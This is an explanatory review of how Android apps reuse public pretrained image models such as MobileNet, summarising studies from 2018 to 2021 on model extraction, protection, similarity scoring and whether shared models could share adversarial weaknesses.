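# Reuse of public pretrained models in mobile apps, and whether it gives unrelated apps the same weaknesses

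## How a public model ends up inside an app

Many phone apps use neural networks for tasks such as applying face filters, scanning text and identifying plants. Some apps send a picture to a company's server, which runs the network and returns the answer. Others run the network on the phone, where it is called an on-device model. *Smart App Attack* (Huang and Chen, 2022) points out that on-device models save bandwidth, reduce delay, keep private pictures on the phone and work without a connection.

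Training a network from scratch is expensive, so app developers often start from a pretrained model, a network that someone else has trained on a large general dataset and published for others to use. In their study of Android apps, *Robustness of on-device Models*, Huang, Hu and Chen (2021) found MobileNet, Google's family of small image networks for phones, more often than any other pretrained model. Since 2018, researchers have opened thousands of Android and iPhone apps to see how many of the models inside are based on the same few public ones. They are interested partly because of security, since an attack that works on one app might also work on unrelated apps that contain nearly the same network.

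### Why developers reuse models

A neural network is a chain of arithmetic steps called layers. Most layers multiply the numbers they receive by a stored set of numbers, the weights, and pass the result on. To train a network, developers feed in labelled examples, meaning examples with known answers, and adjust the weights until the outputs come close to those answers. This takes a lot of computation and a lot of examples. ImageNet, the collection on which Google trained MobileNetV2, holds 1.4 million images in 1,000 categories. The maker of an app that spots spoiled fruit has nowhere near that many labelled images, and Huang, Hu and Chen give the shortage of labelled data as a main reason why reuse is popular.

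Reusing a pretrained model greatly reduces the amount of training data needed. The documentation for Google's *MediaPipe Model Maker*, a tool that adapts existing models to new tasks, recommends about 100 examples for each category the app should recognise. Retraining generally takes several minutes, according to Person (2023) in *5 things to know before customizing your first machine learning model*. Broader tasks need more data. Person had hoped to detect golden retrievers in general, but that would have taken many more photographs, so she trained a model to recognise her own three dogs instead.

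Cost explains why developers reuse models, and the limits of phones help to explain why so many reuse the same ones. A network for a phone has to be small and fast as well as accurate, and designing one is specialist work that Google and a few others have already done. For this reason, *Mobile-Friendly Deep Learning for Plant Disease Detection* (2025) compared only MobileNet versions 1 to 4 and the similar EfficientNet family on images of crop diseases. The candidates had between 2.7 and 31 million weights. The published weight file for MobileNetV2 without its last layers takes up 9.4 megabytes. Language models are much larger. *Less Is More* (2026) describes an app whose code listed seven of them at one time or another. The larger of the two that reached users, Google's Gemma 4 E2B, takes up 2,583 megabytes and needs a phone with at least 8 gigabytes of memory. The developers dropped two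 others as too large without downloading them.

### What stays and what changes

In an image network, the first layers respond to simple patterns that occur in almost any picture, such as edges and patches of colour. Later layers respond to more specific patterns, and the final layer turns those into a score for each category in the training data. The backbone is everything before the final layer, though some sources, such as Development Seed's *Transfer learning, fine-tuning and hyperparameter tuning*, use the word for the whole pretrained network. The backbone converts a picture into a list of numbers, called features, which are useful for many tasks besides the original one. The final layer is harder to reuse, because scores for ImageNet's 1,000 categories, such as jackfruit and syringe, don't help an app that examines moles.

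The standard lesson in replacing that layer is the *transfer learning* tutorial from TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning project. It uses MobileNetV2 and 2,000 photographs of cats and dogs. The developer downloads MobileNetV2 without its classification layers. This network turns a photograph of 160 by 160 pixels into a block of 5 × 5 × 1,280 numbers, and averaging over the 5 × 5 grid leaves 1,280 features. A new final layer multiplies each feature by its own weight, adds the results and one constant, and produces a single score for cat or dog, so there are 1,281 numbers to train. In this method, called feature extraction and the lightest form of reuse, the developer freezes all the other weights, so training leaves them exactly as Google published them. After ten passes through the photographs, the network correctly sorts about 96% of the pictures held back from training.

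Fine-tuning then trains part of the backbone too. In the tutorial's second stage, the developer unfreezes the backbone above its first 100 layers and trains at a tenth of the earlier step size, so that the weights change only gradually from their published values. Accuracy rises to nearly 98%. Sources differ slightly on when to fine-tune. Huang and Chen favour it when the dataset is large and the new task differs from the old one, while TensorFlow recommends it when the dataset is large and very similar to the original. Under either recommendation, a developer with a few hundred pictures would freeze the whole backbone.

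Huang and Chen follow the same tutorial to show how little of the public model changes under feature extraction. They count 156 layers in the complete MobileNetV2, 154 of them below the classification head. Freezing those 154 leaves about 98.7% of the layers identical to the public base.

The percentage counts every layer equally, whether it has a hundred thousand weights or a handful, and here that understates the copying. A 9.4-megabyte file at four bytes per number holds well over two million numbers, compared with 1,281 new ones, so more than 99.9% of the numbers in the finished cat-and-dog network are Google's. For the fine-tuned version, with 100 layers frozen, the same layer count would give only about 64%. These percentages don't measure behaviour, since a pet classifier and a mole classifier can share 154 layers and have no answers in common.

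### The file inside the app

According to *THEMIS* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), Android developers usually train a network from scratch, fine-tune one from TensorFlow Hub (Google's public repository of pretrained models) or take a public one as it is. They then convert it to TFLite, the phone format that Google now calls LiteRT, often rounding the weights more coarsely to save space, and pack the resulting file into the app. Apple's equivalent format is Core ML. A model file contains the network's structure, its weights, a specification of its inputs and outputs, and sometimes the list of labels, according to *SoK* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on such models and how to defend against those attacks. On Android the file usually sits in the app's assets folder, as *Stealthy Backdoor Attack to Real-world Models in Android Apps* (2025) notes. Everyone who installs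 the app therefore has the file, and *THEMIS* reports that most developers leave it unprotected, so researchers can often read the structure and weights directly. Some developers encrypt their models, and in a small trial for *THEMIS*, an established extraction method failed on nearly half of the encrypted ones. Counts of reuse therefore cover only the models that researchers managed to open.

The count also consists mostly of TFLite models. *THEMIS* reports that TFLite accounts for nearly 50% of apps that use deep learning "in the past two years", but Huang and Chen gave nearly the same figure for the same two-year span in 2022, so the years it covers are unclear.

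Developers can add a model to an app without choosing a network themselves. For face detection, for example, they can add an SDK, a ready-made software package that supplies the model. According to Google's documentation, all features of ML Kit, its SDK for such tasks, use models trained by Google unless the developer supplies another. Some of these models are bundled, which means that the build process puts a copy inside the app. Others stay outside the app, and Google Play Services, the background software on most Android phones, downloads and manages them. According to Google's *Detect faces with ML Kit on Android*, the bundled version of face detection adds about 6.9 megabytes to the app and the other version about 800 kilobytes. A count of model files inside apps would therefore include every bundled copy but miss the apps that rely on a shared model managed by Google Play Services.

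### Five ways for two models to be related

Studies of reuse tend not to distinguish between several ways an app's model can relate to a public one. It may be a copy that came inside an SDK, like the bundled face detector. It may be an unmodified public model that the developer chose and shipped as published. Google's quick-start code for LiteRT does this, with a file named mobilenet_v2.tflite in the assets folder and scores for the 1,000 ImageNet categories as output. It may be a fine-tuned derivative, which keeps some of the public weights and changes or replaces others. The studies usually apply that term to feature extraction too, so the cat-and-dog network is a fine-tuned derivative in their sense. A developer can also use only the architecture, meaning the number, type and shape of the layers, and train it from random weights. Finally, the model may be unrelated, sharing neither architecture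 nor weights with the public one.

Researchers can tell these apart in three ways. They can compare file hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from a file's bytes. Identical files have identical hashes, and changing one byte produces a different hash. They can also compare weights, checking layer by layer whether two networks store the same numbers. Or they can compare architectures, checking only whether the layers match in type, shape and data format.

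| Relation to the public model | File hash | Weights | Architecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy inside an SDK | Same in all apps with that version of the SDK | Same | Same |
| Unmodified public model | Same as the published file, unless the developer converted it | Same, unless the developer rounded them | Same |
| Fine-tuned derivative | Different | Same in the frozen layers | Same except near the end |
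| Same architecture, trained afresh | Different | Different | Same |
| Unrelated model | Different | Different | Different |

Comparing file hashes is the strictest test for a copied model. A match is close to proof of copying, but retraining only the final layer changes the hash, so researchers who rely on hashes alone will miss every modified copy. Comparing architectures is too loose a test, because it also counts networks whose developers took only a published design from Google. These networks are a poor guide to shared weaknesses, since most of what could make two networks fail on the same input lies in the weights.

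Identifying reuse therefore depends mostly on comparing weights, which can also miss copies. Fine-tuning all the layers changes nearly every weight a little, so under a test of exact equality the result looks like a network trained from scratch. Rounding the weights has the same effect. In the 2021 study, Huang and colleagues subtract one layer's weights from the other's and count a match only where the difference is zero. They also treat data format as part of the architecture, so an 8-bit copy of a 32-bit public model would fail both the architecture and weight comparisons unless the reference set included the 8-bit version.

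None of the tests distinguishes a model that came with an SDK from a public model that a developer chose, because the file may be the same in both cases. Telling them apart requires separate information about which SDKs an app includes. Huang and colleagues traced a large block of identical models to one Google vision framework and removed it before comparing the remaining models with TensorFlow Hub. "Unrelated" also means only unrelated to the models on the researchers' list, so a model derived from a base they left out appears in the last row of the table.

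### Adversarial examples, transfer and monoculture

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a network get it wrong. The network labels the original picture correctly but mislabels the altered one, even though a person can hardly tell them apart. Someone who has the network's weights can calculate how a small change in each pixel would affect its error, and combine many changes that are each too small to notice.

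Transfer happens when an input crafted to fool one network also fools another. Reuse gives a reason to expect it. Anyone can download the public base, and a small change to a picture that scrambles the base's features will scramble them in the same way in every app with the same frozen backbone. The public copy is also easier to work on than an app's TFLite file, which is meant for running a network and does not support further training. However, transfer may fail because each app has its own final layer, which may give little weight to the disturbed features, and because fine-tuning changes the features themselves. Only experiments can show how often such inputs transfer.

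Even an attack that transferred reliably would not be easy to carry out. In their 2026 survey, Huang and colleagues call control over the input a strong and less practical assumption for on-device models, because the phone's owner normally decides what goes into the app. Someone using an app to check their own mole, for example, would gain little by altering the photograph. The assumption is more plausible for an app that reads road signs or identifies banknotes, where a stranger may control what the camera captures.

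A monoculture is a population of systems so alike that one cause can make many of them fail together. The word comes from farming, where a single blight can destroy a whole field sown with one variety. Image networks are generally vulnerable to adversarial examples, so fooling fifty apps with fifty separately crafted pictures would show only that the apps are fragile. In a monoculture, the same picture, or at least the same alteration, would work on many of them. A kind of photograph that the public base model handles badly could also cause errors in every app built on it, without any attacker.

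Whether two apps share weaknesses depends partly on which of the five relations connects their models. Two apps with identical models that prepare the picture in the same way will necessarily make identical mistakes. For fine-tuned derivatives, the outcome depends on how much of the base model survives and what the new layers do with it. There is less reason to expect common failures in networks that share only an architecture. This leaves two questions that need separate answers. The first is how common reuse is among the models inside apps, and which of the five relations accounts for it. The second is whether that reuse creates shared weaknesses, so that one crafted input could defeat many unrelated apps.

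## The first counts of Android apps with their own models, 2018 to 2020

The earliest large count dates from 2018, the year after Google, Apple, Facebook, Tencent and Baidu all released software for running neural networks on phones. For *A First Look at Deep Learning Apps on Smartphones*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2019) downloaded the 500 most popular free apps in each of Google Play's 33 categories, 16,500 in all, in early June 2018 and again in early September. The number of apps using deep learning (neural networks with many layers) rose from 166 in June to 211 in September. Those 211 apps made up 1.3% of the sample but accounted for 11.9% of its downloads.

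Nearly all of the 27% rise in three months came from existing apps that adopted deep learning, rather than from changes in the popularity charts. The June and September lists have 11,710 apps in common. Among these, 48 added deep learning between the two dates and 5 dropped it, so the number using it rose from 147 to 190. This increase accounts for 43 of the 45 extra apps.

### Searching apps for traces of a framework

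Most developers run neural networks with a framework, a ready-made library that loads a model file and does the arithmetic. Each framework leaves recognisable text in the app's compiled code. Libraries that use TensorFlow, for example, contain the string "TF_AllocateTensor". Xu and colleagues built a tool that unpacked each app and searched for traces of 16 frameworks. To catch apps with engines their developers had written themselves, the tool also searched for general terms such as "neural network" and "convolution". The researchers checked these hits by hand and found 34 such apps.

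This method wrongly counts apps that include a framework but never run a model, and it misses apps whose custom engines contain none of the search terms.

In September 2018, TensorFlow was the most common framework, with 51 apps, followed by TFLite with 31 and Tencent's ncnn with 28. TFLite had been in only 12 apps in June, so its count had grown by 158%. (Xu and colleagues report growth of 258%, but that is 31 as a percentage of 12.) TFLite was still well behind TensorFlow, though it led in later studies.

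The researchers also used app descriptions and contents to work out what each app used its network for. The networks processed images in 149 apps, text in 26 and audio in 24. The most common uses were retouching portraits (97 apps) and detecting faces (52). Only 11 apps classified images, which is what a public ImageNet model does as published, though the retouching apps could still have used a public backbone.

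### What the 2018 models looked like

Finding a framework in an app is easier than finding its model. Xu and colleagues searched the assets folder of each of the 211 apps for files that a known framework could load, and obtained 176 models from 71 apps. They could analyse 98 of these models, from 42 apps, so their findings about model structure come from a fifth of the apps they had identified. The other apps may have hidden their models or downloaded them after installation. Some of the extracted files were in undocumented formats, including the format used by Parrots, the private framework of SenseTime, a Chinese company that sells face-recognition software to other developers. *SoK: All You Need to Know About On-Device ML Model Extraction* (Nayan, Guo and colleagues, 2024) mistakenly gives 211 as the number of models extracted, when it is the number of apps.

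Few of the models were in TFLite format, at most about a tenth, because two-thirds of the TFLite models stored their weights as 8-bit numbers and only 6.3% of all the models did. A comparison with public TFLite models in 2018 would therefore have covered only a small share of the models in apps.

Xu and colleagues mention MobileNet only to compare resource use. The median app model took up 1.6 megabytes of storage, against about 16 for MobileNet. When running, it needed 2.47 megabytes of memory and 10 million arithmetic operations, against 54 megabytes and 500 million. MobileNet and SqueezeNet, another small public network, both needed more resources to run than 90% of the app models the researchers measured.

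This indirect evidence about reuse suggests that most apps in 2018 did not contain a full-size MobileNet. But it covers only TensorFlow and ncnn models with a fixed input size, and MobileNet also comes in narrower versions that need much less computation. A small app model could be one of those, or a public network that a developer had trimmed. The researchers would have had to compare layers or weights to find out, which they did not do.

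Xu and colleagues give one concrete example of identical files. Fotoable, a developer with six deep-learning apps in the sample, put the same library, libncnn_style.0.2.so, in four of them. The library holds the code that runs the network, so the apps shared software but may not have shared a model. Xu and colleagues remark that models are easy to reuse too, but they don't count the models that appear in more than one app. Four apps from one developer would also be weak evidence about whether unrelated apps have the same weaknesses.

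They also checked how well developers protected 120 of the models. They classed 47 (39.2%) as obfuscated, meaning the developer had removed meaningful text such as layer names. Of those 47, they also classed 23 (19.2% of the 120) as encrypted, a group that included any model in a custom format that the usual framework couldn't read. The remaining 73 models had no protection.

### Protection in American and Chinese app stores

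The next large study, *Mind Your Weight(s)* (Sun, Sun and Lu, 2020), was mainly about model protection. It analysed 46,753 Android apps and identified 1,468 that ran machine-learning models on the phone. The paper gives no collection date, but its first version appeared in February 2020, so the apps probably date from 2019 or the very start of 2020.

Sun and colleagues' tool searched for framework names in much the same way as Xu's, but it was better at finding model files. Xu's tool expected each framework's usual file format, but 24 of 100 apps that Sun and colleagues checked by hand followed no clear naming convention. They therefore also looked for folder names such as "models", then discarded files that were very small or had an unlikely type, such as a picture. To detect encryption, they measured how random each file's bytes looked. Encrypted data looks almost perfectly random, while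 the ordinary model files they sampled had visible patterns.

Sun and colleagues tested the tool on 219 apps known to use machine learning and 219 known not to. It missed 30 of the first group and flagged none of the second. They report a miss rate of 6.8%, which is the 30 misses divided by all 438 apps. Dividing by only the 219 apps that use machine learning gives about 14%. The count of 1,468 is therefore likely to be too low, mostly because the tool misses apps with unusual frameworks.

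The apps came from three stores, which differed a great deal. The numbers of apps with protected models come from slides that Sun and colleagues presented in 2021.

| | Google Play | Tencent My App | 360 Mobile Assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apps collected | 12,711 | 2,192 | 31,850 |
| Apps with on-device models | 178 (1.4%) | 159 (7.3%) | 1,131 (3.6%) |
| Of these, apps that protect their models | 47 (26%) | 78 (49%) | 741 (66%) |
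| Protected models that no other app shares | 75% | 50% | 19% |

The best-known result is that 41% of the apps with on-device models, 602 of 1,468, did not protect those models at all. But 77% of the 1,468 apps came from 360 Mobile Assistant, the Chinese store where protection was most common. On Google Play, 74% left their models unprotected. That figure is more relevant to American and European apps, although it comes from only 178 apps.

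Counting models instead of apps gives a different result. Sun and colleagues found 6,522 models, of which 4,254 were unprotected. That is 65%, although they report it as 77%.

### The 66% of protected apps

Encryption protects a model while it is stored in the app. To run the model, the app has to decrypt it into the phone's memory, where someone who controls the phone can copy it. Sun and colleagues built a second tool to automate this. It copied the decrypted model just before the app released the memory holding it. They describe the method as unsophisticated, but it was enough in most of the successful cases.

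The abstract reports that the researchers extracted models from 66% of the apps that use protection, but they tried only 82 of the 866 protected apps. They chose 23 at random from the protected Google Play apps and picked 59 from the Chinese stores, partly because many other apps used the same models. The network ran in 29 of the 82 apps, and the tool extracted a model from 18 of those. Some of the others couldn't be installed on the test phones, and many Chinese ones required a local phone number or bank account.

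Eighteen of 29 is 62%, not 66%. Those 18 apps are also 22% of the apps the researchers tried and 2% of all the protected apps in the sample. The 62% is still the fairest measure of how well the tool works once a network is running, but a sample of 29, selected partly for popular models, is too small to give a rate for protected apps in general. *DeMistify*, a 2024 study, tested a similar attack on a larger sample. Its tool worked on 1,250 of 1,511 popular Google Play apps with on-device models (82.7%), though these may include apps that never encrypted their models.

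The 18 extractions mattered for many more apps, because someone who copied a model out of one app would also have the model used in other apps. Sun and colleagues found 347 apps with the same models under the same protection, which is 40% of the 866 protected apps (their paper gives 43%).

### One file in 81 apps

Sun and colleagues computed a file hash for every model they found and looked for matches between apps. The most widespread protected model, SenseID_Motion_Liveness.model, was in 81 apps, most of them unrelated. It performs liveness detection, checking that the camera is pointed at a live person rather than a photograph. Another model, a 60-kilobyte face detector, was in 77 apps.

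SenseTime and competitors such as Face++ sell SDKs with the models already inside, and app developers buy a licence instead of training their own. At the time, Face++ charged between $50,000 and $200,000 a year for a licence that works offline. A vendor that sells the same model to dozens of customers has good reason to encrypt it. Sun and colleagues found protection in more than 79% of the apps that used SenseTime's framework, and 82% of the encrypted SenseTime models appeared in more than one app. Xu and colleagues could not open these files in 2018, so their analysis of model structure left out one of the most likely places to find copies.

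Across all vendors and stores, only 22% of protected models were unique to one app, but the Chinese stores heavily influence this figure. On Google Play, three-quarters of protected models were unique to one app.

Comparing hashes could both understate and overstate how many unrelated apps had the same model. If a vendor encrypted one model with two different keys, the hashes would not match. Vendors also issue several versions of a model. Sun and colleagues found eight different SenseTime models for reading text from ID documents, each in 21 apps on average, so even SenseTime's customers did not all have the same file. On the other hand, not all the apps that shared a model were independent. In 60 cases, several apps used the same SDK licence, and in one case 12 apps did. Sun and colleagues suspect theft, but a company that publishes several apps could also reuse its own licence, and then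 the apps would be related.

Liveness detection is a more worrying security case than the mole-checking app in the previous section, because someone who applies for a loan in another person's name controls the camera and gains by fooling the app. Sun and colleagues found more than 100 banking and loan apps with on-device models, and they argue that if the liveness model leaked from any one of the 81 apps, all 81 would be easier to deceive.

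The study found the same model in many apps, but it did not try a crafted input on several of them to measure how often one attack would work. Identical model files make it plausible that an attack would work on more than one app, but apps can crop pictures differently or require a higher score before they accept a face, and a bank can run further checks on its own servers.

It also found 872 apps with liveness detection, or 59% of those with on-device models. This figure is less certain than the count of identical files, because Sun and colleagues inferred each app's functions from names and text in its libraries. An app would count if it included an SDK that can perform liveness detection, even if it used the SDK only for something else, such as face filters.

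### No comparison with public models

Sun and colleagues showed that copies of commercial models were common, at least in the Chinese stores. Such copies are the first of the five relations in the previous section's table, a copy inside an SDK. The study matched files only by hash, so it could not identify fine-tuned derivatives. It also compared the apps' files only with each other, not with a collection of public models, so a match showed that two apps had the same file, but not whether the vendor had trained the network from scratch or started from a public base.

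Their figures for sharing also cover only the encrypted models and leave out the 4,254 unprotected ones, about two-thirds of the total. Copies of public models were most likely to be in that larger group, since developers have little reason to hide a model they downloaded for free. An unmodified, unencrypted MobileNet could have been in a hundred apps without affecting the 22%.

Neither study shows what share of app models came from MobileNet or any other public network. Xu and colleagues compared app models with well-known networks, but only on the resources they use. Sun and colleagues compared file contents, but only between apps. In 2021, Huang and colleagues directly compared the models in Google Play apps with those in TensorFlow Hub, a public repository.

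## Comparing Android app models with TensorFlow Hub, 2021

In *Robustness of on-device Models*, Huang and colleagues wanted to attack app models through the public models they were derived from, so they first had to identify each app model's source. They downloaded 62,822 apps from Google Play in categories where image processing is common, such as photography, social and shopping. They don't say when, but their web references are from 2020, so they probably downloaded the apps that year.

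Their tool unpacked each app and looked for files with the usual TFLite names. It then loaded each file, ran it on random data and discarded any that didn't work. This left 267 models from 101 apps. Photography apps supplied 108 of the models, and business apps supplied the fewest, 24. Of the 267 models, 255 were convolutional networks, which developers normally use for images, and the other 12 were recurrent networks, which process sequences such as text. Most of the apps had more than one model, either because they had several features or because one feature needed several models.

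The 101 apps are 0.16% of the sample. In September 2018, Xu and colleagues found TFLite in a similar share, 31 of 16,500 apps (0.19%). But Xu's team took only the most popular apps, and Huang's team must have gone much further down the charts, where neural networks are probably rarer.

### Scoring two networks for structure

To compare two networks, Huang and colleagues turned each one into a list with one entry per layer. Each entry gives the layer's name, the shape of its output and its data type. Their example, "MobilenetV1/Conv2d_0/Relu6,[1,112,112,32],uint8", describes a layer that produces, for one picture, a grid of 112 by 112 points with 32 numbers at each point, each of them 8-bit. Two layers match only if their names, shapes and data types are all the same.

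The structural score comes from the longest common subsequence, which is the longest series of layers that occurs in both networks in the same order, with gaps allowed:

structural similarity = 2 × matched layers ÷ total layers in both networks

Suppose a public network has ten layers, nine in the backbone and a final one that scores 1,000 categories. A developer keeps the nine and replaces the final layer with one that scores two categories, fresh and spoiled fruit. Nine layers match and the two networks have twenty layers in total, so the similarity is 2 × 9 ÷ 20, or 0.9. The formula doubles the matches because each match covers one layer in each network, so two identical networks score 1. If the developer also inserts a layer halfway through, the same nine layers still match, because the matching allows gaps, and the score falls only to 18 ÷ 21, or 0.86.

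Huang and colleagues called two networks highly similar if their similarity score was at least 0.8. In the 2021 paper, they said only that they had set this threshold by experiment. A year later, Huang and Chen explained that it came from a pilot study of Android apps with fine-tuned models, but they didn't report how many apps they looked at or how the scores varied.

Because a match requires all three parts to agree, small changes can hide a copy. Rounding a public network's 32-bit weights to 8 bits brings the score down to 0, and so does removing the layer names. Changing the picture size has nearly the same effect. A network that takes pictures of 224 by 224 pixels might produce a 112 by 112 grid in its first layer, while the same network set up for 192 by 192 pixels would produce a 96 by 96 grid. Almost every later layer would also have a different shape, even though the weights could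 be identical. A high score is therefore good evidence that two networks have the same design, but a low one is weak evidence that they don't.

### Scoring two networks for weights

For pairs that reached 0.8 on structure, Huang and colleagues also compared the weights. They went through the two networks position by position, subtracted one layer's weights from the other's, and recorded "true" if the result was zero and "false" if it wasn't. The second score uses the longest unbroken run of "true":

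parametric similarity = longest run of identical layers ÷ total layers compared

In the fruit example, a developer who froze the whole backbone would have nine identical layers followed by a different one, for a score of 9 ÷ 10, or 0.9. If the developer had also retrained the last four backbone layers, only the first five would be unchanged, and the score would be 0.5. The score would be 0 if the developer had retrained all ten layers, or had copied the design and trained it from random weights. The structural score is 0.9 in all four cases.

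Scoring similarity by the longest run of identical layers suits ordinary fine-tuning, in which developers keep the early layers and change the later ones. It works badly when a single layer in the middle is altered. If the fifth layer of the frozen backbone differed slightly, eight of the ten layers would still be identical, but the longest run would be four and the score would fall from 0.9 to 0.4.

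Many layers have no weights, such as those that add two results together or replace negative numbers with zero. Huang and colleagues don't explain how they scored these layers. Two such layers have no weights to subtract, so they might count as identical even in networks that have nothing else in common.

### Most app models resembled another app model

Huang and colleagues first compared the 267 app models with each other. Of these, 234 (88%) had a structural similarity of at least 0.8 to another model, and 213 of those had a parametric similarity of 100% to at least one other.

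Most of this comes from one software package, Google Mobile Vision, a framework that detects faces, barcodes and text. The researchers traced 182 of the models to it and describe them as identical. Since the framework does three different jobs, the 182 are presumably many copies of a few networks rather than copies of one.

Some of the 182 files labelled Mobile Vision may have come from ML Kit, the product Google has since replaced it with. Google's documentation lists the option to bundle the model inside the app as an advantage of ML Kit on Android, which suggests that Mobile Vision normally kept its models outside the app. Either way, Google supplied the models, and the developers did not choose a network themselves.

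Excluding the 182 leaves 85 models. Of these, 52 were structurally similar to a model used by another app or for another feature, and 33 resembled nothing else in the collection. Some of the 52 resembled models in other app categories. Huang and colleagues also found seven pairs of identical models, each pair in two different apps: four pairs of image classifiers, two of object detectors and one of face detectors. They suggest that the developers used the same public model or that one took it from the other's app.

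Of the 213 models with an exact match in weights, 182 were Google's and 31 were not. The seven pairs account for only 14 of those 31. The other 17 may be models that contain a complete copy of another model plus something extra. One reported example is a model in Google's Photos Go that is the same as one in an app called GIF dd except for one additional layer.

Huang and colleagues drew a network diagram with a line between any two models that scored above 0.8 on both measures. They then used the Louvain method, a standard algorithm for finding groups with many links among their members. The seven main clusters it found followed the models' tasks, such as classifying images, detecting objects, separating a picture into regions and reading text. Several clusters had links to the image classifiers. The researchers attribute this to image classifiers serving as the backbone for the more advanced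 tasks. Models that generate text or change a picture's artistic style had few links.

They also report that 75% of the "highly-similar models" had the same structure as MobileNet. They don't say 75% of what, but they probably mean the 52 models that were similar to another model and not from Mobile Vision, since three-quarters of 52 is 39 and three-quarters of 234 isn't a whole number.

### Half of the rest matched a Hub model

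Huang and colleagues then compared the 85 models with 91 from TensorFlow Hub and noted the most similar public model for each. For 43 of the 85, that model was at least 80% similar in structure. They checked these 43 by hand.

Twenty-one of the 43 matched MobileNet version 1 or 2. Another nine matched COCO SSD MobileNet v1, which finds and labels objects in a picture and is built on MobileNet, so at least 30 of the 43 derive from the MobileNet family. Seven matched DeepLabv3, which divides a picture into regions such as person and background. Two matched InceptionV3, an image classifier, two matched the Google Mobile Object Localizer, one matched SqueezeNet, and one matched PoseNet, which locates people's joints. None of the 85 closely matched a public model for text or speech.

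Huang and colleagues report the counts in the table below and the first percentage, which is for 43 of the 85 models. The other percentages come from dividing their counts.

| Models | Number | Share of the 85 | Share of all 267 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 80% similar in structure to a Hub model | 43 | 50.6% | 16.1% |
| – MobileNet V1 or V2 | 21 | 24.7% | 7.9% |
| – COCO SSD MobileNet v1 | 9 | 10.6% | 3.4% |
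| – DeepLabv3 | 7 | 8.2% | 2.6% |
| – InceptionV3 | 2 | 2.4% | 0.7% |
| – Google Mobile Object Localizer | 2 | 2.4% | 0.7% |
| – SqueezeNet | 1 | 1.2% | 0.4% |
| – PoseNet | 1 | 1.2% | 0.4% |
| No close match in the Hub | 42 | 49.4% | 15.7% |
| Google Mobile Vision | 182 | left out | 68.2% |

MobileNet accounts for a quarter of the models that developers chose or built themselves, but only 8% of all the models in the apps. Leaving out the 182 Google Mobile Vision copies makes sense when measuring how often developers adapt public models. For shared weaknesses, those copies matter more than the 43 models with nearly the same structure as a model on the Hub, because exact copies are the most likely to fail on the same inputs. Together, the two groups make up 225 of the 267 models (84%).

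The 43 models came from at most 43 apps, or about one in 1,460 of those that Huang and colleagues downloaded.

### 61% or 51%

The 50.6% in the table matches the paper's results section, where Huang and colleagues report that 43 of the 85 models (50.59%) other than the 182 copies are more than 80% similar in structure to a Hub model. In the introduction and conclusion, they give the share as 61.18%.

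The two figures can't both be right. The higher one, 61.18%, is 52 of the 85 models, the same number that resembled another app model in the first comparison. The researchers probably repeated that result where they meant to give the result of comparing apps with the Hub. The lower figure is more reliable because their list of public bases adds up to 43.

The introduction also uses the figure 50.59% for a different finding, that this share of the models "have more than 43.93% of the same parameters" as a public one. This probably means only that the median score was 43.93%, since the middle model in a ranking of 85 is the 43rd, and 43 of 85 is 50.59%. If so, it is a coincidence that 43 models also passed the structural test.

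### Whether the 43 inherited public weights

Huang and colleagues call all 43 models fine-tuned, but a match in structure would also include models whose developers used the public design without its trained weights. The evidence on weights is better but incomplete.

The clearest cases of reuse are six models with a parametric similarity above 95%. They make up 14% of the 43 models, 7% of the 85 and 2% of the 267. MobileNetV1 has 66 layers by the researchers' count, so a model based on it can exceed 95% only if at most three layers have changed. The developers of these six models must have frozen all or nearly all of the backbone.

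For the other 37, Huang and colleagues say that there are "always some layers" with the same weights as the public model. If those layers contain thousands of weights each, it's hard to explain the match except by copying. But if layers without weights count as identical, the statement is much weaker evidence of copying.

For the attack experiment in the same paper, the researchers picked ten models based on MobileNet. They list each model's similarity to the public base without saying which kind of similarity it is. Seven of the ten scores are below 80%, so they can't be structural similarity, which is at least 80% for all 43 models. They are presumably parametric similarity. The scores run from 30% for an app that checks whether fruit has gone bad to 98% for one that identifies skin cancers.

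Five of the ten scores fall between 45% and 48%. The five apps sort shopping items, recognise actors, judge road conditions, identify flowers and label ordinary ImageNet categories. Perhaps their developers happened to freeze about the same number of layers, for example by following the same tutorial. It seems at least as likely that something in the measurement stopped the run of identical layers at about the same point. The ImageNet app supports the second explanation. Its model file, mobilenet_v1_1.0_224_quant.tflite, shares its name with Google's published 8-bit MobileNetV1 and does the same task, so it looks like an unmodified public model. A copy of the reference model should score 100%, but this one scores 48%. The copy on the Hub may have had slightly different weights, or one changed layer may have cut the longest run short.

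Another score on the list, 74.96%, could be a share of layers only if the network had more than 550, and no MobileNet has that many. The researchers may have calculated this column in some way they don't describe. These percentages are an unreliable measure of how much of the public model each app kept, although they may still be good enough to rank the apps.

Huang and Chen's 2022 follow-up study ran into the same difficulty. They examined an app that checks photographs for skin cancer and found that the structure of its model matched MobileNetV1. From the parametric similarity, they concluded that the developer had fine-tuned every layer of the public model. But the parametric score is 0 whether a developer retrains every public layer or starts from random weights. Their conclusion is plausible because a developer with few pictures of skin cancer would have good reason to start from the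 public weights, but this inference is based on the developer's situation, not the model file.

Even where the weights come from a public model, the 21 MobileNet models don't all share one set. Versions 1 and 2 are different networks, and Huang and colleagues don't say how many models matched each. Google also trained each width of MobileNet separately, so the narrower versions have their own weights. Both papers illustrate their method with the first layer of a MobileNetV1 from an app. That layer produced 32 numbers at each point of the grid in the 2021 example and 16 in the 2022 example, so app developers were using the narrow version as well as the full one. The largest group that shares a single public ancestor is therefore probably smaller than 21.

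### Models the search could not find

Searching by file name misses some models, which is why Sun and colleagues had also looked at folder names. Huang and colleagues searched by file name and kept only the files that loaded. This removed files that weren't models, but also any models that developers had encrypted. Developers have less reason to encrypt a public model than one of their own, so the 267 may contain too large a share of public models.

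The search also missed models that Google Play Services downloads separately. Google recommends separate downloads to ML Kit developers who want a smaller app and automatic updates, so the 182 is likely an undercount for Google's own models.

Huang and colleagues chose app categories related to images, so it is unsurprising that 96% of the models were convolutional networks and that the close matches were all image models. No text or speech models matched, but the sample included few of them. The study doesn't show how often developers of translation apps or keyboards reuse public models.

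The last limitation is that Huang and colleagues compared the apps with only 91 public models. Martins (2023), in *TensorFlow Hub ❤️ Kaggle*, counted more than 2,300 models on the Hub in March 2023. The Hub had grown since the study, and many of those models were probably not in a phone format, but developers could convert them to TFLite themselves. Developers can also download models from other collections, such as the Model Zoo that Huang and Chen mention.

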